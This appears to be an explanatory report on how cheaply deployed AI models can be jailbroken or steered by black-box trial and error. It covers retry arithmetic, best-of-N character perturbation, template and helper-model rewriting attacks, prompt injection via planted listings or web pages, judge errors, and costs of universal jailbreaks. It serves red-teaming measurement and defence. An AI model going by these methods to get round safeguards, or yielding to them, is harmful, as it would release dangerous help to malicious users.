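# How cheap it is to steer deployed AI models by black-box trial and error

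## What trial and error against a model is, and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

Most people who use a deployed AI model have black-box access, which means they see the text that goes in and the text that comes out, but not the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), gradients or internal scores. This is enough for trial and error, in which someone writes a message, looks at what the model does, changes the wording and sends it again. Steering a model means changing its behavior in a way its operator did not intend, by changing only the text it receives.

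Trial and error against a model means sending it a text, observing the result, revising the text accordingly, and repeating, keeping the best version so far. The work can be done by a person, a short script, or a second language model that reads each reply and writes the next attempt. In the simplest version, a program tries random changes to the same request, without using earlier results to revise it, until one gets through.

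People can use this loop in at least four settings. The best known is jailbreaking, where a user wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. The user writes the whole message, often a whole conversation, and sees the full response, whether it is a refusal, a partial answer or a complete one. A seller who wants a shopping assistant or an AI search engine to recommend a product controls only one of the several listings or web pages that the model reads, and the only feedback is whether and where the product appears in the list.

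Researchers whose papers are reviewed by AI control the manuscript. They get unusually detailed feedback, because a review includes a score and usually a written list of complaints. The last setting involves agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other software. An agent chooses tools largely by their names and descriptions, so a tool's developer can rewrite the description and check whether the agent now picks the tool.

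Jailbreakers steer their own conversations, while the seller, the author and the tool developer plant text that steers somebody else's. A jailbreaker sees the result of every attempt, but makes each one through an account that the provider can watch. A seller doesn't see what the assistant tells a shopper, so to get feedback the seller has to pose as a shopper, or test on a stand-in model and hope that the result carries over to the real one.

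Prompt injection is planted text that contains instructions to the model. The Decoder gives hidden text on a web page as the standard example. Planted text can also steer a model without instructions, as when a product description is worded in a way that the model happens to favour. A model that resists attacks from its own user may be less resistant to planted text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attacks on GPT-5.6 came directly through chat, and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content.

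### Counting the cost

The basic unit is the target call, meaning one response generated by the model someone is trying to steer. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared eleven jailbreaking methods under equal budgets and chose this unit because every black-box method has to query its target, whatever else it uses. Providers also limit and monitor that access, so each call carries some risk of detection. Outsiders can count calls but can't measure the computation inside a closed model. The study counts every response separately, so ten responses from one batched request are ten target calls.

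An attacker call is one response from a helper model that writes or revises the attempts. Attacker calls can substitute for target calls, since a method may revise each attempt at length with the helper and then query the target only a few times. The provider then sees very little of the work.

Some researchers prefer to measure an attack's total computation in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. He and colleagues object that outsiders can only estimate this figure for a closed model, and that two attacks with the same total may query the target very different numbers of times. Dollars are easier to grasp. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of a run against GPT-4o at $9, with up to 100 tries per request. The run succeeded on half of the requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research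 organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak would vary more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

An API bill doesn't include the hours a skilled person spends thinking up an approach. It also doesn't reflect the risk of being flagged. Safeguards flag suspicious requests or answers, and an attacker who collects enough flags can lose the account. An attack that costs a few cents in fees may therefore still be difficult for somebody who can't easily open new accounts.

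A budget is the most that an attacker will use, in any of these units, before giving up. Success within budget, written ASR@B (ASR stands for attack success rate), is the share of goals reached in at most B target calls. If someone tries 200 forbidden requests and 120 of them produce a forbidden answer within 20 calls each, ASR@20 is 60%. Stating B is essential because, against some models, an attacker can reach almost any success rate by choosing the number of tries.

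### When tries are independent

Suppose each try succeeds with chance p, and no try affects any other. All of k tries fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For small p there is a handy approximation: an attacker needs about 0.7/p tries for even odds and about 2.3/p for a 90% chance.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes recent values of p for attacks that seek help with chemical weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and gives each one's "chance of a break within one attempt". The table below shows three models released in November 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

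| Model | Break rate in one attempt | Tries for even odds | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 50 | 164 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 30 | 99 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 12 | 40 |

A person can type fifty attempts in an afternoon, and a script can make them in a few minutes. So if the formula applied as it stands, a one-attempt success rate of 1.4% would offer very little protection against a persistent attacker.

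The benchmark includes multi-turn attacks, so a single attempt may take several calls to the target model. These are also not a beginner's attempts, because Gray Swan runs public contests partly to collect attacks for its tests. The table leaves out the work already done to find attacks worth trying.

The same arithmetic can turn a run of failures into an upper limit on p. Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed an email assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 attempts to steer it through planted messages. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 straight failures rule out any p above about 0.05%, at 95% confidence. Willison still advised against using such a system wherever an injection could do irreversible damage. That seems right, because the limit applies only to attempts like those already made, and a new kind of attack could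 have a higher p.

Repeated attempts also compound scoring errors. Most studies use another model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in a thousand as a success, then after 1,000 tries about 63% of requests will seem to have succeeded, even if the target model never gave a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues knew of this problem and checked every apparent success by hand. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports a blind human audit of two automated judges. Of the answers each judge marked as unsafe, humans found only 14% harmful for one judge and 79% for the other. Success rates over thousands of tries are therefore somewhat suspect unless a person has checked the answers.

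### Why fifty tries may not be enough

Now suppose instead that 1.4% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. The one-attempt rate is the same, but the success rate stays at 1.4% no matter how many times each request is retried. The mistake is to treat an average over many requests as the chance that each one succeeds. Gray Swan's headline rate is a single number per model, so we can't tell from it which case applies.

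The difference between the two cases matters more to some attackers than to others. Someone who would accept any forbidden answer can move on to a new request after each failure. Each try is then a fresh draw from the whole pool of requests, and fifty tries give about even odds of success. Someone who needs one particular answer can't switch requests, so the average success rate is nearly irrelevant to them.

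Real sets of requests fall in between. Suppose that out of 100 requests, ten succeed 10.4% of the time per try and ninety succeed 0.4% of the time, which again averages 1.4%. After 50 tries each, nearly all of the ten have succeeded but only about 18% of the ninety, for a total of 26%, where the simple formula gives 51%. After 164 tries the total is 53%, where the formula gives 90%. The formula gives too high a total because the easy requests tend to succeed early, leaving the attacker with hard ones that have a much lower p.

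Published curves have this shape. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections from Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent tries at 4.7% would give 38% and then 99%. So the formula is nearly right at ten attempts and badly wrong at a hundred. With Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, without extra safeguards. Independent tries at 17.8% would have got there by the eighth. (With the safeguards on, the figure at 200 was 57.1%, and in a constrained coding environment it was zero throughout.)

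These are older models, and newer ones do better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, in a Gray Swan test where the rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.5%. A rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts could mean that every attempt has about a 0.13% chance of success, in which case more attempts would keep raising the rate, or that the model fails at once in 2% of cases and holds indefinitely in the rest. Telling these apart requires results at several numbers of attempts, which only some developers publish. In a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic gave success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for Opus 4.8, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta did not show how the rate changed with repeated attempts.

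Success rates vary between attackers as well as between requests. Gray Swan's figures on its public contests list 4,508 participants, 5.7 million messages and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. Participants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, and if every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone who sent that many would have succeeded. Only 1,179 people did. Some of the others presumably sent only a handful of messages, so the figures don't isolate skill, but they fit poorly with a single p shared by all attackers. Break rates also varied by target, from 0.3% per attempt on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest in the November 2026 contest.

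Research on this slowing goes back to Hughes and colleagues, who first posted their work in December 2024. Their method, best-of-N, is blind retrying in nearly pure form. A program makes random character-level changes to a forbidden request, sends the result and repeats until something gets through or N tries have gone by. The team ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, answered 0.6% of them when asked once in plain words. With 100 altered versions per request the figure was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. In other words the first hundred tries achieved more than the next 9,900. Across models the results lay close to a power law,

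−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. With text inputs, the team could use the first 1,000 tries to forecast the result at 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average.

At 500 tries, altered prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the same prompt did, depending on the model. When the team re-sent an altered prompt that had already worked once, it worked again only about 20% of the time. A successful jailbreak of this kind is often a wording that has a higher p than most but still needed some luck to work.

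*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the power law comes from. The retry formula holds for any single request, so the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially. The paper confirms this for individual requests in several datasets, including the best-of-N data. The average over requests falls more slowly because a few requests have an extremely small p and keep failing for a very long time. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). The slope of the whole curve therefore depends on how common nearly impossible requests are. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of requests. Every request eventually succeeded against it, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

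If the spread of difficulty determines the curve, one can measure the spread cheaply and predict the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SABER. They assume that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α+β), is the one-try success rate. For large N the result is

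ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter to watch is α. When it is small, many requests sit close to zero, and each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the unbroken share by only 10^(−α). (The paper remarks at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly. Its own formula implies the opposite.)

Three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, scored by the same judge, show how much this matters. The one-try rates below are the means of the fitted distributions, and the last two columns are measurements.

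| Attack | α | β | One try | 200 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, a model trained to append adversarial text | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 67% | 75% |
| Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 99% | 99.97% |
| Random character changes | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 83% | 93% |

ADV-LLM has the highest success rate of the three attacks on a single try but the lowest, by a wide margin, at 200 tries, so one-try rates are a poor guide to which attack is most dangerous when repeated. If each try independently had a 27% chance of success, more than 99% of requests would be broken by the fifteenth try. Instead, a quarter were still unbroken after a thousand. The formula predicts that reaching 95% would take tens of millions of tries, though that extrapolation is too long to trust.

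SABER's forecasts are good over shorter distances. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points across twelve combinations of attack, target and judge. The obvious alternative, plugging each request's observed rate into the retry formula, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as one that can never succeed. However, the Beta assumption failed or nearly failed a statistical test in three of the twelve combinations, apparently because too many requests had success rates near 0 or 1, a milder version of the case where some requests always succeed and the rest never do.

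Biroli also disputes the power law. In Biroli's experiments on small open models, the exponent climbed steadily with the number of tries, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand. Biroli's explanation is that very hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies. The requests that first succeed around the Nth try are roughly those with p near 1/N, since easier ones have usually succeeded already and harder ones usually need more tries. If there are fewer and fewer of these requests as N grows, the share still unbroken falls faster than a fixed power law predicts. Biroli fitted a five-parameter model to the first 100 tries and used it to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. On two models, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta approach.

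This result is worrying for defenders because it means a curve that looks flat at a few hundred tries may steepen later. But the evidence comes from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Most of the runs also added noise directly to the model's numerical encoding of the text, which an outsider can't do to a closed model, although a check with ordinary character changes gave the same pattern. Benchmarks also produce a sharp upturn unrelated to the model, which appears once only the hardest request in the test set is left.

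A filter in front of the model should change the number of attempts an attacker needs in a simpler way. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) tested a second model that reads each incoming prompt and blocks suspicious ones, and found that it stopped about 99.7% of randomly altered prompts. If the 0.3% that pass are as likely to work as the rest, the attacker needs about 330 times as many tries for the same result, and the curve keeps its shape. The paper's own estimate is about 500 times. Both the multiplier and the unchanged curve depend on that assumption, which may not hold, because random alterations look strange and the filter seems to block them partly for that reason. One version of the filter missed two of the unaltered HarmBench requests. An attacker who noticed this would stop altering prompts at random and look for wordings that seem ordinary.

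### What feedback adds

So far we have considered blind retrying, where an attacker learns only that an attempt failed. More feedback can reduce the number of tries. Someone blindly trying combinations on a lock with four ten-digit dials may need 10,000 tries. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 40 are enough, because they can solve one dial at a time. The loop's last step, keeping the best version so far, also depends on feedback about partial progress. A flat refusal provides almost none, but a product's rank or a paper's score can provide it, since it may improve a little before the attacker gets everything they want.

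*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measures how much information, in bits, each reply carries about whether an attack is succeeding. It proves that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the information per reply and ε is the chance of failure the attacker will tolerate. Halving the information per reply therefore doubles the minimum. If I is a tenth of a bit and the attacker tolerates a 1% chance of failure, the minimum is about 66 queries.

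They tested the relation on seven models and three tasks: jailbreaking, extracting a hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and recovering text that a model was supposed to have forgotten. For attacks that adapted to the replies, the number of queries fell in almost exact inverse proportion to the information in each reply. Attacks that only kept paraphrasing a request needed far more queries, and richer replies barely helped them, as one would expect since they ignored the replies. An attacker who saw only the answer typically needed about a thousand queries. Adding the model's probabilities for each word cut that to about a hundred, and showing its full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

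These figures are best read as orders of magnitude. The middle figure relies on word probabilities, which are internal scores and so fall outside black-box access as defined above. One of the two adaptive methods was designed to follow gradients, which users of a closed model don't have. The theorem is about learning a hidden fact, so it fits stealing a system prompt better than searching for a wording that works.

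Kaneko and Baldwin also say that an attack needs roughly 1/ε queries when replies carry almost no information, and log(1/ε) when they carry some. This fits poorly with the retry arithmetic, in which even blind retrying with a fixed p needs only about ln(1/ε)/p tries to bring the chance of failure down to ε. So feedback need not change how the number of queries depends on ε to be useful. It can raise p as the search goes on, so that the fortieth try is more likely to succeed than the first. For a request that starts with a p of one in ten thousand, this may make an otherwise hopeless search short.

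Whether that happens in practice depends on the model. The networking company Cisco attacked 15 models with single messages and with multi-turn conversations, in which the attacker can respond to the model's replies. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% with conversations for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1. All three Amazon Nova models tested resisted the conversations better than the single messages.

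How a model refuses may explain some of the variation. He and colleagues found that AutoDAN-Turbo, a method that bases its next strategy on the target's last reply, did much worse on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models than on the Llama models. They suggest that the gpt-oss refusals were so uniform that they gave the method little useful information. Best-of-N, which doesn't use the refusals, succeeded far more often than AutoDAN-Turbo on the gpt-oss models.

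## Laboratory comparisons of jailbreaking under equal budgets

Researchers who propose a new jailbreaking method usually choose their own number of tries, so readers can't directly compare success rates across papers. He et al. reran eleven published methods under the same cap of 100 calls to the target model per request. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and five models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4o. Refusals, blocked answers and warm-up queries counted toward the cap. They stopped working on a request as soon as the judge, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4, marked a reply as harmful.

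Three of the methods use sets of fixed templates, which are prewritten wordings that fit around any request. Each set has five or eight templates, and there is nothing left to try once they have all been used. One method, the best-of-N of Hughes and colleagues, uses random variation. The other seven use a helper model, here the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, to write or revise the attempts.

The table gives averages over the five target models for six of the eleven methods. The last column is the average number of target calls divided by the success rate.

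| Method | Success within the cap | Average target calls | Target calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, best set | 90.7% | 8 at most | under 9 |
| Random variation | 81.3% | 42.5 | 52 |
| Helper: best rewriting method | 98.7% | 3.9 | 4 |
| Helper: tree search | 70.3% | 40.3 | 57 |
| Helper: step-by-step refinement | 60.8% | 47.8 | 79 |
| Helper: genetic search | 27.7% | 80.4 | 290 |

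Eight good templates did better in eight calls than six of the seven helper-driven methods did in a hundred. The call count excludes the time people spent writing those templates and discarding worse ones, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Random variation also beat six of the seven methods on average, but its lead over one of them, a helper-driven method, comes mostly from gpt-oss-120b. That method did well elsewhere but scored zero out of 200 on this model. It broke 47 out of 100 requests from a second collection on the same model, so the zero looks more like a failed run than evidence that the model is robust. Without gpt-oss-120b, the method scores 82.4% and random variation 83.9%.

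### The ranking depends on the cap

In tree search, the helper develops several lines of attempts at once and drops the weak ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, tree search succeeds on 60.5% of requests at 5 target calls, compared with 43.5% for random variation. At 100 calls, random variation leads by 96.0% to 91.5%. That gap is only nine requests out of 200 and could be chance, but the same reversal appears on JailbreakBench, the second collection, when results are averaged over all five models. There, tree search leads by 36.4% to 27.2% at 5 calls, the two tie at 59.6% at 30 calls, and random variation leads by 78.6% to 71.6% at 100.

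Where the lines cross depends on the target. On GPT-4o, random variation was still far behind at 100 calls, with 54.5% against 85.0%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger reversal on Vicuna-7B, a small older model. A rewriting method with five separate searches of up to five rounds each beat a fixed template with a single reply, by 64% to 32%. The team then cut the rewriting method to one search and gave the template five replies, so that each had at most five, and the template won by 66% to 16%. A researcher could have published either ranking in good faith, but the experiment used only 50 requests and can't separate the effect of changing the number of replies from the effect of changing how the rewriting method explored.

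### Calls per success

*TRACE*, a paper on multi-turn attacks, sets out the reasoning behind the table's last column. If an attacker works through n requests and spends c calls on each on average, the total is n·c calls for n·ASR successes. The n cancels, which leaves

calls per success = c / ASR

For random variation this is 42.5/0.813, or about 52. For the best rewriting method it is 3.9/0.987, or about 4. (*TRACE* (2026) allows any unit of effort in place of calls.)

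The average of 52 calls per success includes calls used on requests that never succeeded. Random variation failed on 18.7% of requests, using all 100 calls on each. The requests that succeeded took about 29 calls each, and the failures add another 23 per success. The average ranged from 25 calls per success on Llama-3.1-70B to 118 on GPT-4o.

The number of calls per success also depends on the cap, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If every request had the same chance p of succeeding on each try, the number would be 1/p at any cap. On JailbreakBench, random variation succeeded on 9.2% of requests at the first call, so an attacker who gave each request one call and moved on would need about 11 calls per success. With a cap of 100, the figure is 59. An attacker who would accept any forbidden answer therefore needs fewer calls if they give up on each request early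 and try another.

Other researchers have tried to combine success and effort in one score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) counts a success as 1 if it comes on the first call, and the value falls with the square of the number of extra calls, to 0.8 at the cap. A method that always succeeds, but only on its last permitted call, scores 80%, while one that succeeds on the first call for 79% of requests scores 79%. That seems a poor summary for anyone who cares about detection, because the first method scores higher despite making far more calls. The 0.8 floor is also a setting chosen for the paper.

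*The Great Pretender* (2026) defines success differently, counting a request as broken only if all k repeats of the attack succeed, so the success rate falls as k grows. This is a sensible test of whether an attack is reliable enough to reuse, but it understates the danger from someone who needs the answer only once.

### Work the target never sees

The best rewriting method needs few target calls because the helper checks each draft and may send it back for rewriting several times before the target receives anything. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 60% success on JailbreakBench with a single target call per request, but used 17.5 helper calls on average. Step-by-step refinement needed 13 target calls to reach the same success rate, but only 7.1 helper calls. To reach 90%, the rewriting method needed 4 target calls and 30.3 helper calls, while another helper-driven method needed 82 target calls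 and 20.0 helper calls. None of the seven methods needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success.

For most attackers this is an easy trade, since a 7B model can run cheaply on their own machines.

The choice of helper made little difference for most methods. When the team replaced Qwen with Mistral-7B and reran the HarmBench requests, genetic search rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, but the other six methods moved by 5.1 points or less. Random variation, which has no helper, fell from 81.3% to 78.4% between the two sets of results, so differences of about three points between methods are probably noise.

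### Newer targets

In a second experiment, He and colleagues tested newer closed models with 100 requests and a cap of 20 calls to the target model, and added a method of their own.

| Method | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, best set | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Random variation | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| Tree search | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| Best rewriting method from the first experiment | 31% | 54% | 21% |
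| He and colleagues' own method | 85% | 80% | 46% |

The older methods do much worse here. The fixed templates had succeeded on 97% of the same requests with GPT-4o, but succeeded on only 33% with GPT-5. This experiment used a stricter judge, but that explains little of the drop, since the same templates' success rates fell by only 3 and 6 percentage points on the two gpt-oss models when the judge changed. So the newer models were harder to break with known templates.

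The new method reached an 85% success rate on GPT-5 with an average of 7.19 target calls and as many helper calls. That is about 8.5 target calls per success, compared with about 31 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team built the method after seeing which older ones worked, so it was expected to beat them in the comparison. The absolute level matters more to defenders than this lead. A small open helper model and a few target calls per request were enough against a leading model of 2025.

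There are fewer results on more recent models. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tested another helper-driven method on Claude Haiku 5.5, where its success rate rose from 14% at 5 target calls to 31% at 40. Tree search reached 25% at 40 calls. On five open models, the new method averaged 84.4% at 10 calls and gained only 2.4 points by 40. A larger budget helps more against a hard target, because most requests succeed against an easy one within the first few calls.

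In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four current flagship models in July 2026. They found many reusable jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two, but they did not include attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

### Computation as the unit

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that a cap on calls doesn't account for most of the computation an attack uses. They instead count floating-point operations across the target, any helper and the judge, using the standard approximation of about 2 operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) processed. Their main measure is the average computation per request at the point where half the requests have succeeded.

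The comparison covered three kinds of attack, each run for up to ten steps on open models of at most 8B parameters, with ten repeats of each run. Two of the attacks, random choice among fixed templates and step-by-step refinement by a helper, need only black-box access. The third, gradient search, uses the model's weights to find text that makes the model comply. The figures below are for HarmBench, in trillions of operations, and "never" means that the attack did not reach 50% within ten steps.

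| Target | Templates | Helper refinement | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example answers | 52.4 | never | never |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | never |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Increasing model size mainly hindered gradient search. Going from 0.5B to 7B parameters multiplied the computation that gradient search needed by 20, but multiplied it by only 2.8 for templates, which still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model within ten steps. The factor of 20 overstates the gain in resistance, because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and each step therefore takes roughly 15 times as much computation, whether or not the model refuses more often.

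Later training sometimes undid earlier safety gains. Tulu 3's developers published the model at each training stage, so the stages can be compared. Jailbreak templates succeeded on every request to the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Their success rate fell to 50% after training on example answers, then rose to 67% after training on human preferences between answers and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. This is only one model family, but it shows that the version a company releases is not necessarily the safest one it has made.

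Extra safety training for Qwen3 4B cut the ten-step success rate of helper refinement from 98% to 75% and barely changed the result for templates, but it raised the success rate of gradient search from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this increase occurred because the training used natural-language attacks, whereas gradient search produces strings unlike anything the model saw.

The computation needed to jailbreak the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. Template attacks needed the most for requests involving harassment and bullying, and the least for requests for help with cybercrime. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that safety datasets cover some harms much more heavily than others. An overall success rate would then understate how easily an attacker could get help with cybercrime.

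The paper's absolute compute totals are somewhat doubtful, because several are smaller than its own formula gives for a single judgment. The judge is an 8B model that, according to the paper, reads about 2,000 tokens per reply, which comes to about 32 trillion operations by that formula. Whatever the cause of the mismatch, judging accounts for a large part of the compute in the attacks that use the least, and a human attacker could do it by reading the reply.

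### Which unit is right?

He et al. prefer to count target calls because a provider can see and limit them. Ehghaghi et al. reply, in effect, that calls are not equal. One step of gradient search runs the target more than a hundred times, yet a cap of ten steps counts it the same as trying one template. Measuring computation puts gradients, helpers and judges on a common scale that doesn't depend on the hardware, and analysts can convert it into time, energy or money. It also follows older practice in computer security, where engineers rate a lock or a cipher by the work needed to break it. On this view, a defense succeeds if it makes attacks take more work than they are worth, even if they remain possible.

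The disagreement is about whether an attacker can trade one resource for another. Seventeen calls to a helper model on a home computer may take about as much computation as seventeen calls through a monitored account, but only the calls through the account can get it closed. In a black-box attack, the provider runs the target model, so the attacker pays per token instead of running the computation.

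Computation also doesn't seem to be scarce at this scale. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran templates or helper refinement on 200 requests in half an hour to an hour on a single graphics processor, or at most 18 seconds per request. Gradient search took one to three minutes per request. It therefore seems better to measure budgets in target calls for closed models, where someone is monitoring use, and in computation for open models that attackers run themselves, where a cap on calls has no effect.

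Attackers can use gradient search against a closed model only indirectly, by running it on an open stand-in and sending the resulting text to the target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tuned text on Qwen2.5 0.5B and tried it on Qwen3 8B, it jailbroke the target on 15% of requests, and more computation on such a weak stand-in did not raise that rate.

Money is a third possible unit. Timm and colleagues combine the API price of one attempt with the number of attempts needed, and estimate that finding a reusable jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They call a jailbreak reusable if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons.

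### Judges, repeats and accounts

All these comparisons depend on automatic judges. The judges' errors add up over repeated tries, which favors methods that make many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, random variation had the highest raw success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the share of judge-marked successes that humans confirmed.

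That audit was a hard test because the researchers had first discarded every reply that another judge considered safe, including the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Their correction is also a little harsh, since an attacker who gets a useless answer can keep trying. But only replies marked as successes count toward a success rate, so errors on those replies matter more than overall accuracy suggests.

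The worst way to judge whether a jailbreak worked is to search the reply for refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data and measured a 96.0% success rate with phrase search, but 2.7% when a model graded the replies. Many of the replies that phrase search counted as successes only translated the request back into English.

Judges can also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 replies labelled by humans. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it marked as harmful was harmless. Three general chat models caught 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. The judge that Timm and colleagues used for their leaderboard wrongly marked 2.3% of harmless replies as harmful and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. If these patterns carry over, the first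 experiment by He and colleagues probably overstates success because it used a dedicated classifier. The second may understate it because GPT-4o was the judge and only its top score counted as a success.

There is some direct evidence on the second judge, GPT-4o. It marked two successes among the replies to almost 2,000 random-variation messages sent to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even if both were errors, it wrongly marked only about one reply in a thousand as a success. But most of those replies were presumably plain refusals, so this is weaker evidence about how it judges the stranger replies that templates and rewriting tend to produce.

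The tests by He and colleagues also don't measure how often simply repeating a request would succeed. The researchers ran every target at temperature 0, a setting at which a model picks its most likely next word and so tends to give the same reply to the same message. Deployed chatbots usually sample with some randomness. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. A grading model found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. Some of the success that researchers credit to clever rewording may come from repeated attempts, at least on weak models.

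None of these experiments included account bans. In the tests by He and colleagues, a blocked reply used up one call and the run continued, whereas a real provider might close the account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because submitting harmful queries for judgment often got accounts suspended. If a provider flagged every attempt and closed an account after 20 flags, the averages from the first experiment imply that random variation would use up two to three accounts per success, while the best rewriting method would get about five successes per account.

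## Priced searches and expert hours against deployed models

Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon or a cyberattack has dozens of questions, and a wording that works for one may fail for the next. They need a universal jailbreak, a reusable way past a model's safeguards that works on most harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI has measured how much finding one costs in API fees, and the UK AI Security Institute has measured how many hours of expert work it takes, both on commercial models with the providers' filters running.

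### FAR.AI's search

Timm and colleagues ran the tests for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard in June and July 2026. They started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, and the others change its framing, encode it or follow up on the model's first answer. The blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) chose another 500.

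The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each domain. Half asked for dangerous technical details without giving a motive, and half were openly malicious. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three rounds. They first tried each combination on 8 requests from a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, with the same pass mark. They then ran the combinations that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

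| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found, estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found, estimated above $14,000 |

The table counts a combination once even if it works in several domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports an average cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber alone. The post also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but this goes beyond the results, because neither the random search nor the expert's list produced a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

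Repeating requests without a jailbreak rarely worked. The team sent each of the 360 requests ten times and got at least one harmful answer to 15 of them from Grok 4.5, to one each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and to none from Claude Fable 5. Nguyen and colleagues had used repetition to get harmful answers to half of their requests from the much older Llama 2-7B, but they repeated each request 100 times.

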